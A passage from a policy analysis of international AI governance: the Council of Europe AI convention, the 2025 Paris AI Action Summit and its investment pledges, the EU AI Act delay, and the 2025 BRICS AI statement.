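Under the final compromise, governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each government must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

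The second route gives governments wide discretion. Under the explanatory report, they can use administrative or even voluntary measures, and do not necessarily need new legislation. A government could therefore try to meet its duty by pointing to company promises like those made at Seoul. Still, Hoxtell goes too far in describing the treaty as excluding the private sector. A party that did nothing about private AI would break a binding obligation, and the compulsory declaration the Commission fought for at least puts each government's choice on record.

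The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government register of signatures and ratifications, lists three declarations on how the treaty will apply to companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly. The EU will apply them through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not name them. Critics of Bletchley wanted harms such as loan refusals by AI on the agenda. Under this treaty, a person whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan could have quite different protection in Norway, the EU and Ukraine.

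### The national security exclusion

The two main negotiators, the United States and the EU, swapped sides on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it. The officials reasoned that this would make it harder for governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, to join, and that states which respect rights should not excuse themselves on security grounds. But EU member states, which had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans eventually gave way.

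The national security exclusion has limits. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers "dual-use" systems when they are used for other purposes. Civil society groups also counted as a success the wording that lets governments leave out security activities "with the understanding that" these respect international law and democratic institutions. That gain looks smaller beside the December 2023 draft, in which three of the four proposals covered only "essential" security interests and allowed the exclusion only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final exclusion uses neither word. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether, as it does outside the Council's founding statute.

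### Civil society outside the drafting group

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry had observer status, so the process was formally more open than the closed session at Bletchley. They could speak in plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but only governments sat in the group that wrote the text. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes Euractiv's report that the United States had requested this arrangement to keep countries' positions private. The report also claimed that the Council's secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if members had agreed to it.

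Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that leaks had made the talks harder. Both reasons are plausible, since diplomats concede more easily in private. But the drafting group's papers were confidential, so the observers could not consult their own members about them, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they received. Industry was also shut out, but this hurt it less because the American delegation was already defending the outcome most companies preferred. Civil society did win some points, including the requirement to assess effects on human rights and wording on the environment in the explanatory report.

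Before the last round of talks, more than 90 organisations and academics warned of a "hollowed-out Convention" in an open letter supported by CAIDP, a research group on AI policy. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, feared "a blank check for Big Tech". Karine Caunes of CAIDP was "disappointed" that the final text did not fully cover the private sector, where Caunes believed the AI systems with the greatest impact were.

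European institutions also criticised the treaty. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose staff had sat in the EU delegation, thought the text had departed from its original aim, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

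### A weaker treaty for more states

The negotiators answered that a strict treaty with few members would achieve less than a flexible one with many. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee, argued that the rules had to be binding but leave governments room to fit them to their own laws. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members also prioritized wide participation. They had a precedent in the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention, which set out general principles and spread well beyond Europe. The EU members could also compromise more easily because the AI Act would protect people in the EU regardless of the treaty's terms. A weak treaty posed a greater risk to people in countries without such a law.

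So far the concession has brought signatures but few commitments. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories: the EU, fifteen European states outside it, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May.

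The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still missing must come from member states. Slow ratification is normal for such treaties, and the cybercrime convention took more than two years to come into force. However, Hoxtell considers US ratification under President Trump highly unlikely, even though the United States signed on the first day and the other negotiators had rewritten the scope to suit it.

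Uruguay, which signed in September 2025, is the only signatory from the Global South. The other four Latin American states that negotiated the treaty have not signed, and no BRICS member has. This is partly because, for now, only Council members, the EU and the states that helped negotiate the text may sign. Any other country, such as Kenya or India, must wait until the convention is in force and then receive an invitation, which requires the consent of every party.

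The treaty's appeal may also be limited because it offers other states no computing power, funding or technology, although it encourages parties to help them act consistently with its terms. Even so, Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and Cameroon have shown interest in becoming observers, so some governments in the Global South want a place in a rights-based forum.

### UNESCO's broader, non-binding text

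A rights text with far wider support already existed. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, and it now applies to all 194 member states. The members that adopted it included China, India, Brazil and most African countries. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time and rejoined in 2023.

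UNESCO's Recommendation is in some ways bolder than the convention. It states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, while the convention's negotiators dropped their list of banned practices. It also has a chapter on development and international cooperation, which makes it more attractive to governments that want access to AI as well as protection from it. BRICS leaders endorsed it in 2025. But governments could accept its strong wording more easily because a recommendation is not legally binding. Someone harmed by a social scoring system cannot bring a claim based on the Recommendation alone.

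## Paris, February 2025: from safety to investment

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. "Action" largely meant getting people and companies to use AI, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than caution.

### A broader programme

The French Foreign Ministry's guide to the summit, *AI Action Summit* (2025), lists five themes: AI for public services and the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The future of work was among the subjects Britain left to other forums in 2023.

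The preparation was also more open. Some 30 countries and international institutions sat on a steering committee, and more than 800 people from governments, companies, research and NGOs had been meeting in working groups since the summer of 2024. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 representatives at Bletchley.

Just before the summit, Burns (2025) noted in *The Paris AI Action Summit* that the organisers had also invited contributions from the public. But their website described citizens, start-ups, large corporations and researchers as all facing "the same question". Burns thought these groups' interests were too different for them to share one question, and expected the big technology companies to leave Paris more powerful.

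Safety now came under the "trust" theme, and much of the discussion of it took place at side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control. CSIS described Yoshua Bengio, whose team had just published the first full International AI Safety Report, as "omnipresent" at these events. Many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the time of this summit, but none presented theirs on the main stage, where they talked about innovation and showed new products.

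### How much of the money was new?

Macron closed the first day by announcing that French and foreign investors had confirmed €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Much of the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), reads as a sales pitch. He said France had 35 sites available for data centres and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. A friend across the ocean liked to say "drill, baby, drill", he said, but in France investors could simply "plug, baby, plug", because nuclear power stations already supplied low-carbon electricity. He also urged European companies to buy European AI, saying that American and Chinese companies favoured domestic suppliers.

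*FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025), a Reuters list of the main pledges, shows how much they differed.

| Investor | Sum | Nature of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | Financing that could reach this level in later years |
| Brookfield, Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | Plan for AI projects in France |
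| Fluidstack, AI cloud company | €10 billion in a first phase | Memorandum of understanding with the government |
| Digital Realty, data centre owner | Up to €6 billion | Expansion around Paris and in Marseille |
| Amazon | More than €1.2 billion | Announced in May 2024 |
| Equinix, data centre operator | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge |

The Emirates and Brookfield together account for up to €70 billion, almost two thirds of the total, and the Emirati figure is a maximum. Amazon had made its pledge nine months earlier, at France's annual conference for foreign investors. The French telecoms group Iliad also publicised €3 billion of AI spending at the summit, but Lennighan (2025) pointed out in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* that this was ongoing investment rather than a new deal. The announcements don't show exactly how much of the money was new, but Macron's word, "confirmed",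 fairly describes at least part of it.

On 11 February, the European Union announced an even larger sum when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. According to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion in private money for AI in Europe over five years, under an initiative that more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, had announced the day before. The EU would add €50 billion.

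The most concrete part was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies and scientists could train very large models. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) says the EU budget would "derisk" other partners' investment, so public money would bear some of the risk of private projects. The initial EU contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. A trade press article, *Europe not late to the AI race, von der Leyen insists*, concluded that much of the money had "clearly already been pledged".

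Some of the French pledges moved forward. École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, published the announcement of a joint venture between MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral AI and the American chip company Nvidia to build a large AI campus in France. According to a list of investment pledges published by the stock exchange operator Euronext, by 2026 Brookfield planned to raise its investment to €30 billion, with sites near Cambrai and at Escaudain, and MGX and Bpifrance were about to choose a second site worth about €7.5 billion. These projects are more specific than the promises of 2025, but they are still mostly plans.

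### Access through investment

Companies gained a place in the closed session at Bletchley through their models and technical knowledge, but in Paris they could also gain one by offering investment. Several of the largest pledges came from investment funds and data centre owners that do not develop frontier models. They needed land, electricity and fast permits from the state.

Macron's speech is unusually direct evidence of what such access can bring. He said he had heard the investors' message about French slowness "today again", and he promised them a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy". France had rebuilt its burned cathedral quickly by putting one person in charge, fixing a deadline and streamlining procedures, and it would now do the same for data centres. The heads of state would take up "smart regulation" and the protection of the public interest the next day.

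This does not prove that the investors changed French policy. Macron wanted data centres anyway, and his government had already worked with local authorities to find sites. The word "again" also suggests that he already knew the complaint. A government that wants computing power on its own territory has good reason to talk to people who might finance it. But advocates of other policies, such as stricter rules on automated hiring, could not have supported their case by promising the president €20 billion.

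The programme gave business several other opportunities to take part. On 10 February a forum at the Grand Palais brought companies together with governments, researchers, civil society, artists and journalists. Company heads also attended the leaders' meeting on 11 February. Photographs in the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) show Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listening to the American vice president. The same day, companies, banks and investors attended a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus founded by Xavier Niel, the founder of Iliad.

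The French government organised some of the roughly 100 side events, and others were independent. The French Foreign Ministry's guide lists no sponsors, so it is hard to tell who paid for the events. A wider guest list had brought critics to Paris, but they were often not in the same room as the investors. CSIS wrote that civil society, academics and other non-business participants seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit" while industry looked for deals.

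### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance used his first major speech abroad to reject the theme of the first summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", he told the leaders, and pointedly set aside the safety theme that had given the Bletchley meeting its name. The transcript, Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, sets out four aims of the Trump administration:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
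- Governments should avoid "excessive regulation", which could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI should be free of ideological bias and of use for authoritarian censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive. It would "never replace human beings".

Vance hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, but he also set out an industrial policy. The government would ensure that companies built the most powerful AI systems in the United States, with chips designed and made there.

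Vance's main argument against regulation was that it protects companies already on top. He claimed that small firms face endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some simply block European users. This is partly plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers over many more customers. But Vance also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies with an international presence, a position that protects incumbents too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that laws are holding AI back. She often asks people which laws they mean, and told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that many areas have no laws at all, or none good enough.

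In a post for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) welcomed the move away from safety as a "much-needed paradigm shift".

Von der Leyen spoke next, after Vance had left the room. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) called his speech a "rebuke" to Europe, but he and von der Leyen were closer on substance than that suggests. She defended the EU's AI Act and argued that safety was "in the interest of business", then promised to cut red tape. Macron had also promised simpler rules. When he described a European model of AI, he spoke of copyright, human creativity and the protection of children but, as CSIS noted, did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, the ideas on which the EU had based its AI policy since 2020.

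### The statement, and why two governments refused it

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is short and non-binding. Its signatories want to make AI accessible to narrow digital divides, avoid concentration in the AI market, make AI environmentally sustainable, improve its effects on work and strengthen international cooperation. They also want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The few concrete actions they agreed on were to launch a platform and incubator for public interest AI, set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and do more about its environmental impact, without firm commitments.

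The Paris statement refers to safety mainly through the adjective "safe". At Seoul, ministers had hoped to agree on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the French summit, but none of the concrete actions in the Paris statement takes up that work. The omission is good evidence that the agenda changed, because the Seoul text had included this item with a target date.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the text, which had been settled before the speeches. EU member states had unanimously endorsed it by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

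The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain complained that the statement left too much out. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Britain also said, more vaguely, that it would sign only what was in its national interest. It may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, but the security argument was consistent with its earlier focus on severe risks.

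As host, France could choose the theme, broaden the guest list and collect 61 signatures, but it could not get the United States, which has the most important AI companies, to sign even a loose text. CSIS reported that the lack of tangible results had led some European officials to consider calling for an end to the summits and for more work through the UN and other existing bodies.

### Safety researchers, rights groups and the public interest camp

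People who worried about advanced AI saw the summit as a step backwards. Models had become much more capable since Bletchley, and governments were now talking about accelerating. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found the statement so vague that it urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He was not a neutral observer, because Anthropic had benefited from the attention to frontier AI at Bletchley, but independent groups were just as disappointed.

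Rights advocates complained instead that leaders were praising inclusive AI while attacking the rules that might protect people. The programme now included many of the topics the advocates had found missing in 2023, but this had not brought enforceable remedies. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, saw a choice between pushing corporate or narrow national interests and building AI that works for society. Marcus had hoped that a summit about action would start creating incentives to make AI safe and trustworthy.

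The most optimistic verdicts concerned public interest AI. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital believed that people would remember Paris as "the moment where AI was reset as a public asset". He thought summits mattered when they produced institutions and money, and regarded Current AI as a strong result. Macron launched Current AI, a foundation, at the summit to widen access to good datasets, pay for open source tools and measure AI's effects on society and the environment. Its government backers include France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Chile, so it connects the French agenda with development concerns shared by India, the summit's co-chair. Linda Griffin of Mozilla also credited the French with "broadening the tent", and found that people at the fringe events criticised the concentration of the AI market more openly than at any other large AI gathering.

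However, Google and Salesforce are "core partners" of Current AI. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute expected conflicting pressures from its funders and wanted to know who would sit on its governing board. Nyalleng Moorosi, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute and formerly of Google, pointed out that a "public" system may run on a private company's cloud under a contract that leaves the ownership of public data unclear. The government with the benefits chatbot would face this problem if it built its own model but rented the servers.

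Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab, went further in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly. Birhane argued that most public interest projects amount to giving the public more AI, or feeding companies' models more data, on the assumption that technology can solve social problems. This is a weakness in the idea as the summit presented it, because the organisers never made clear what "public interest" excluded. Open datasets in neglected languages would still be useful to people whom commercial developers ignore.

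### Did the change of tone reach the law?

Within days of the summit, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people get redress when an AI system violated their rights. Wachter worried about a "sea change" in regulation and asked how citizens would benefit from losing the chance to go to court, although other legal routes remained. The summit probably didn't cause the decision, because the Commission announced it in its annual work programme, which officials prepare well in advance, but the decision did suit the mood in Paris.

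Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, but this is even weaker evidence of French influence. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of expression and would concentrate on security. That dropped some of the rights agenda but kept the study of severe risks, nearly the reverse of what the Paris statement did. The American shift also came before the summit. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, as Faveri and colleagues recount.

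The later delay to the EU's AI Act is the most important case. The Act bans some uses of AI and places duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, just before the summit, and most high-risk duties were due in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the law came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original August deadline.

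Duties for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of the remaining provisions since August 2026. The amendment also made the Act stricter by adding a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

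The delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing them, in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcing the duties on time would have left companies without this guidance.

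Competitiveness mattered too, but Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had made that argument before the summit, in a 2024 report for the Commission. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement of the final vote, places the amendment among ten packages to simplify EU law in areas from farming to defence, all of which followed a call by EU leaders. The record supports only a limited role for the summit. It gave Macron and von der Leyen a prominent stage to promise simplification, and perhaps made it harder for them to retreat from the promise.

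Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act overregulates, but dismisses the amendments as "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. The sixteen-month delay is nevertheless a substantive change for someone whose bank refuses a loan on the basis of an AI score, because the bank and its supplier need not meet the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027.

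## The BRICS statement of July 2025: what it asks for and what it leaves out

On 6 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the leaders of BRICS adopted a Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio de Janeiro. Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the statement a first for the group. The statement's 21 short paragraphs set out the development framing much more fully than the Bletchley or Paris texts do.

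BRICS began in 2006 as a forum for Brazil, Russia, India and China, and South Africa joined in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2024 and Indonesia a year later, according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. The official count of eleven members includes Saudi Arabia, but *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2025) still described Saudi membership as pending. The group has half the world's population and 44 percent of world output, adjusted for price differences, according to *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit* (D'Auria, 2025), an official account. Without that adjustment, Jiang's figures give about 28 percent of output.

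BRICS decides by consensus, a principle its leaders reaffirmed in the summit's main text, the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025). The AI statement therefore needed the consent of democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, but also of Russia, China and Iran. Ten partner countries, including Nigeria and Vietnam, have looser ties to the group. Three of them, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the statement.

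### Why Brazil put AI on the agenda

Brazil held the BRICS presidency in 2025 and made AI one of its six priorities. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva explained why in February, in *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*, addressed to the "sherpas", the officials who prepare a summit for their leaders. He argued that economic development now always involves AI, so an unequal distribution of the technology could sideline the Global South. He said that AI must not become the monopoly of a few countries and companies, and that large corporations had no right to destabilise nations with disinformation. He wanted to put the state "back at the center of debates", under UN auspices, and to let digital sovereignty prevail over "corporate greed".

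BRICS governments worried about foreign technology before the AI boom. Belli and Min Jiang, in *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS*, call the revelations of Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, a "wake-up call" for the group. He showed that the United States had wiretapped Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The United States later banned supplies to the Chinese manufacturers ZTE and Huawei, and other governments learned that a foreign power could cut off their technology too. In January 2025 the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI technology. The Fudan report notes that China, Russia and Iran were in the most restricted tier and almost all other BRICS members in the middle one. Washington withdrew the rule in May, two months before the Rio summit.

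The statement is milder than the remarks of the summit's host, Lula. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Lula said at the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". The statement names no company and does not use the words "monopoly" or "greed". This may be because the members had to agree on the text, and several of them depend on American suppliers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company, after the Biden administration pressed G42 to give up Huawei equipment. The Emirates would have had little reason to sign an attack on American technology companies.

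Business and civil society both had formal channels to the leaders. The BRICS Business Council sent them recommendations on subjects such as digital trade and regulatory cooperation, and a Civil Council presented a report to a BRICS summit for the first time. According to the BRICS Civil Council, people from 63 organisations across the member countries settled the report's final wording online by consensus. That stage began in May, after the foreign ministers had signed a declaration on AI on 29 April. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* reports that the declaration tied AI to national rules, sovereignty and security. Civil society therefore finished its advice after governments had settled some of the main ideas.

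### The demands

The statement combines ethics, international politics and industrial policy, often in the same paragraph. The last column below gives the main purpose of each demand.

| Subject | What the leaders want | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | AI governance through the UN, with a real say for developing countries | Political |
| Digital sovereignty | Each country's right to make its own AI rules and build its own capacity | Political and industrial |
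| Competition | Market rules that encourage competition and avoid distortions | Industrial |
| Access | Easier access to AI technology, "critical components" and finance | Industrial |
| Copyright | Protection against unauthorised use by AI, with ways to pay owners | Ethical and industrial |
| Work | Protection of workers' rights and wellbeing | Ethical |
| Environment | Lower emissions, energy and water use, and less electronic waste | Ethical |
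| Bias | Tools to find and reduce it, and independent audits | Ethical |
| Artificial general intelligence | Responsible research, and no concentration in a few hands | Political and industrial |

The leaders want to avoid "fragmentation and duplication" of governance efforts "at all costs". This is an indirect criticism of the AI summits, where the host decides whom to invite. In the UN General Assembly, every BRICS member has a vote and developing countries are in the majority. The leaders also promised to help launch two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

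The leaders placed the right to development alongside digital sovereignty. In 1986 the UN General Assembly declared development a human right of every person and all peoples, but the Rio statement treats it mainly as a right of states. The paragraph under that heading supports the right of "all countries" to gain from AI, write their own rules and become technologically autonomous. A government could exercise all of these rights while its poorest citizens gained nothing, and the text gives those citizens no claim against that government. In their main declaration, the leaders also argued that unilateral sanctions violate the right to development of people in the targeted countries, an argument clearly useful to Russia and Iran.

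The "critical components" in the paragraph on access presumably include the advanced chips that American export controls kept from some members. The leaders also want to remove financial barriers to AI research and mention multilateral development banks. They pledge no money themselves, although BRICS has its own bank, which Lula said had invested more than $33 billion in its first ten years.

The demand for payment is more pointed. Reuters' *BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use* (2025), based on a draft, noted that large technology companies, mostly from wealthy countries, had resisted paying copyright fees for the material they use to train models. A Brazilian newspaper or an Indian film studio could earn money from such fees, and paying people for their work is also fair. But Chinese and Indian developers need training data too. The leaders asked for "appropriate"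 protection that allows for "fair remuneration mechanisms", wording that lets each government decide how much its own companies would owe.

The BRICS leaders' approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, differs sharply from the one at Bletchley, which centred on misuse and loss of control. At Rio the leaders asked for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" over AI in general, but their paragraph on AGI warns that ownership by a few actors could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They want AGI research to speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They proposed no tests, danger thresholds or conditions for stopping, which leaves a gap in the safety agenda. The Bletchley declaration also left something out, since it offered no way to share the gains from the models that governments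 were meant to test.

### Open source and standards: fairness and self-interest

In *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, a report by Brazil's public news agency, Cardoso (2025) treated open source as the main demand. The term here loosely means AI models that anyone can download, inspect and adapt. Such a model would give the government with the benefits chatbot an alternative to the foreign company's service. Government engineers could train the model further in local languages and run it on a ministry's servers. Outside researchers could also check it for bias without the developer's permission, and the leaders give this kind of scrutiny as one of their reasons.

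The same clause suits the members' industries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had already released some of the strongest open models, and they gain influence when foreign ministries and start-ups build on them. Members with weaker developers save the cost of training a large model from scratch. Belli also recommends open-source AI as a way to withstand export controls and sanctions, alongside joint purchasing and more varied suppliers. But the leaders only "encourage" open-source development, "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member's leading company can keep its best model closed.

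Openness may not even reduce dependence. Belli (2026) points out in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* that a few dominant firms often build open components into their own closed products and keep most of the value. A state without people who can modify or audit an open model remains in "passive dependency". The government with the chatbot might download a Chinese model and rent American servers to run it, but still be unable to repair it.

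Companies can use the idea of sovereignty to sell their products. Nvidia and Oracle, two American suppliers of AI equipment and services, began publishing explanations of "sovereign AI" in 2024. Belli reads them as suggesting that a government could become sovereign simply by buying the companies' products. The demand for sovereignty, which Lula directed against corporate power, can therefore bring foreign companies new public contracts.

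The leaders also want to stop technical standards from becoming barriers for small companies and developing economies, which is a fair request. A standard may specify how to test a model, document its data or connect it to other software, and buyers and regulators often insist on compliance. If the required test is expensive, a large company can pay for it more easily than a start-up in Addis Ababa. Unfinished standards were one reason for the delay to the EU's AI Act, which shows how much can depend on them.

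Whoever writes a standard gains a commercial advantage, because a company whose methods become the norm has little to redesign. Jiang cites an Atlantic Council analysis from 2021 in which the United States held at least half of the votes in 11 of 39 international standards organisations. Germany and Britain were typically slightly behind, and China far behind. The BRICS leaders want "specialized UN agencies" involved in writing AI standards. Governments have more weight in those agencies, so BRICS members would probably gain influence. The statement's paragraph on standards also mentions the public sector and standards organisations, but not civil society.

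The bloc has not yet been able to use this influence as a group. In July 2026 Jiang found that BRICS still had no effective common arrangements for technical standards, data governance or cybersecurity. Its members differ even on which data a company must store domestically.

### What the statement leaves out

The guidelines "strictly refer" to AI outside the military, so they don't cover autonomous weapons or AI that selects targets, although several BRICS members have large armed forces. The Council of Europe's convention also leaves out national defence.

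The statement makes almost everything else subject to national law. It says governance must operate "under national regulatory frameworks", and it defers to national policies or priorities in its paragraphs on open source, the environment and safety. This makes some of the promises hard to apply. For instance, the leaders warn against "regulatory fragmentation" but also defend every country's right to its own rules.

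The statement creates no new body, budget, deadline or duty to report. Even the companies' voluntary promises at Seoul had a deadline. The leaders at Rio asked for independent audits of biased systems but did not decide who would appoint the auditors or what should happen after a bad result. They did promise to coordinate their positions in other forums and to remain open to revising the guidelines. BRICS leaders returned to AI in their 2026 declaration.

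The statement never uses the phrase "human rights". It refers instead to "fundamental rights", the "right to privacy" and "the rights and interests of humanity". The difference can matter in practice because lawyers often use "fundamental rights" for the rights in a country's own constitution, while "human rights" points more clearly to international treaties that UN experts and foreign governments can invoke.

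It is harder to say whether anyone kept the phrase "human rights" out of the statement. The leaders used it repeatedly in the summit's main declaration, and China, India and Brazil had all signed the Bletchley declaration, which contains it, so none of them refuses the phrase on principle. Ryabkov also counted human rights among the foundations of AI governance when he described the group's position. The contrast between the two Rio texts suggests the omission was deliberate, but separate drafting teams could explain it, and neither text shows which government, if any, objected.

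### Did BRICS widen the ethical agenda?

The Rio statement has a paragraph each on bias, misinformation and mass automation, which Britain had left to other forums at Bletchley. It differs less from the Paris statement, which already covered work, the environment, digital divides and market concentration. The Rio leaders added payment for creative work, independent bias audits and the risk that standards will shut out poorer countries. They also objected to the misuse of cultural heritage in training data and worried that heavy reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to think for themselves.

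*How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?* (Belli, 2025) calls the statement a "unique consensus document" that challenges an order dominated by developed countries and multinational corporations. According to the BRICS Policy Center's *BRICS Summit Declaration Includes AI as a Global Priority*, Luiza Lobato of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro thinks the statement concerns the whole technology market, including digital platforms and social networks. Support also came from Brazilian civil society. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* (Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa, 2025), an analysis for the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, credits BRICS with a significant role in challenging the concentrated power of large technology companies.

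These supporters are right that the leaders addressed ownership and access alongside harm. But Belli somewhat overstates the text by finding in it a need to confront "monopolistic practices", since the leaders only asked for competition without distortions. Some of the ideas also weren't new. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) stresses how closely the statement resembles Beijing's own proposals. The resemblance suggests that China could easily support the host's theme. It doesn't show that China wrote the statement, because Brazil proposed the text and Lula had his own reasons for it.

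A longer list of ethical concerns also does little to help people harmed by an AI system. The Rio statement asks for "effective accountability mechanisms" without describing one, and UNESCO's Recommendation, which the leaders endorsed, is not binding. The Council of Europe's convention, once in force, should at least give people harmed by AI a way to complain.

### Sovereignty as a shield

A more serious objection is that BRICS governments can invoke sovereignty to keep others from examining how they treat their citizens. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes an earlier warning by Jiang and Belli that initiatives branded as digital sovereignty may "disguise ambitions to intensify control". The warning carries more weight because Belli is sympathetic to the bloc's project.

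The members' records give reason for concern. Belli describes a Russian approach that concentrates on security and control of information, and cites research on how such goals can take over an AI sovereignty policy. China imposes controls on AI in advance to protect political and social stability. *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) also links China's "Great Firewall", its internet filtering system, to fears of surveillance and censorship. India is a democracy, but Belli finds that its surveillance technologies have expanded quickly while its rights protections remain undeveloped. South Africa, by contrast, bases its approach on constitutional rights to dignity, equality and freedom.

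Similar language appeared at the UN in 2011 and 2015, when the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc led by China and Russia, promoted a code of conduct for information security that stressed respect for state sovereignty. *Digital Sovereignty in China, Russia, and India* cites critics who saw the organisation as a successful vehicle for "digital authoritarian norms".

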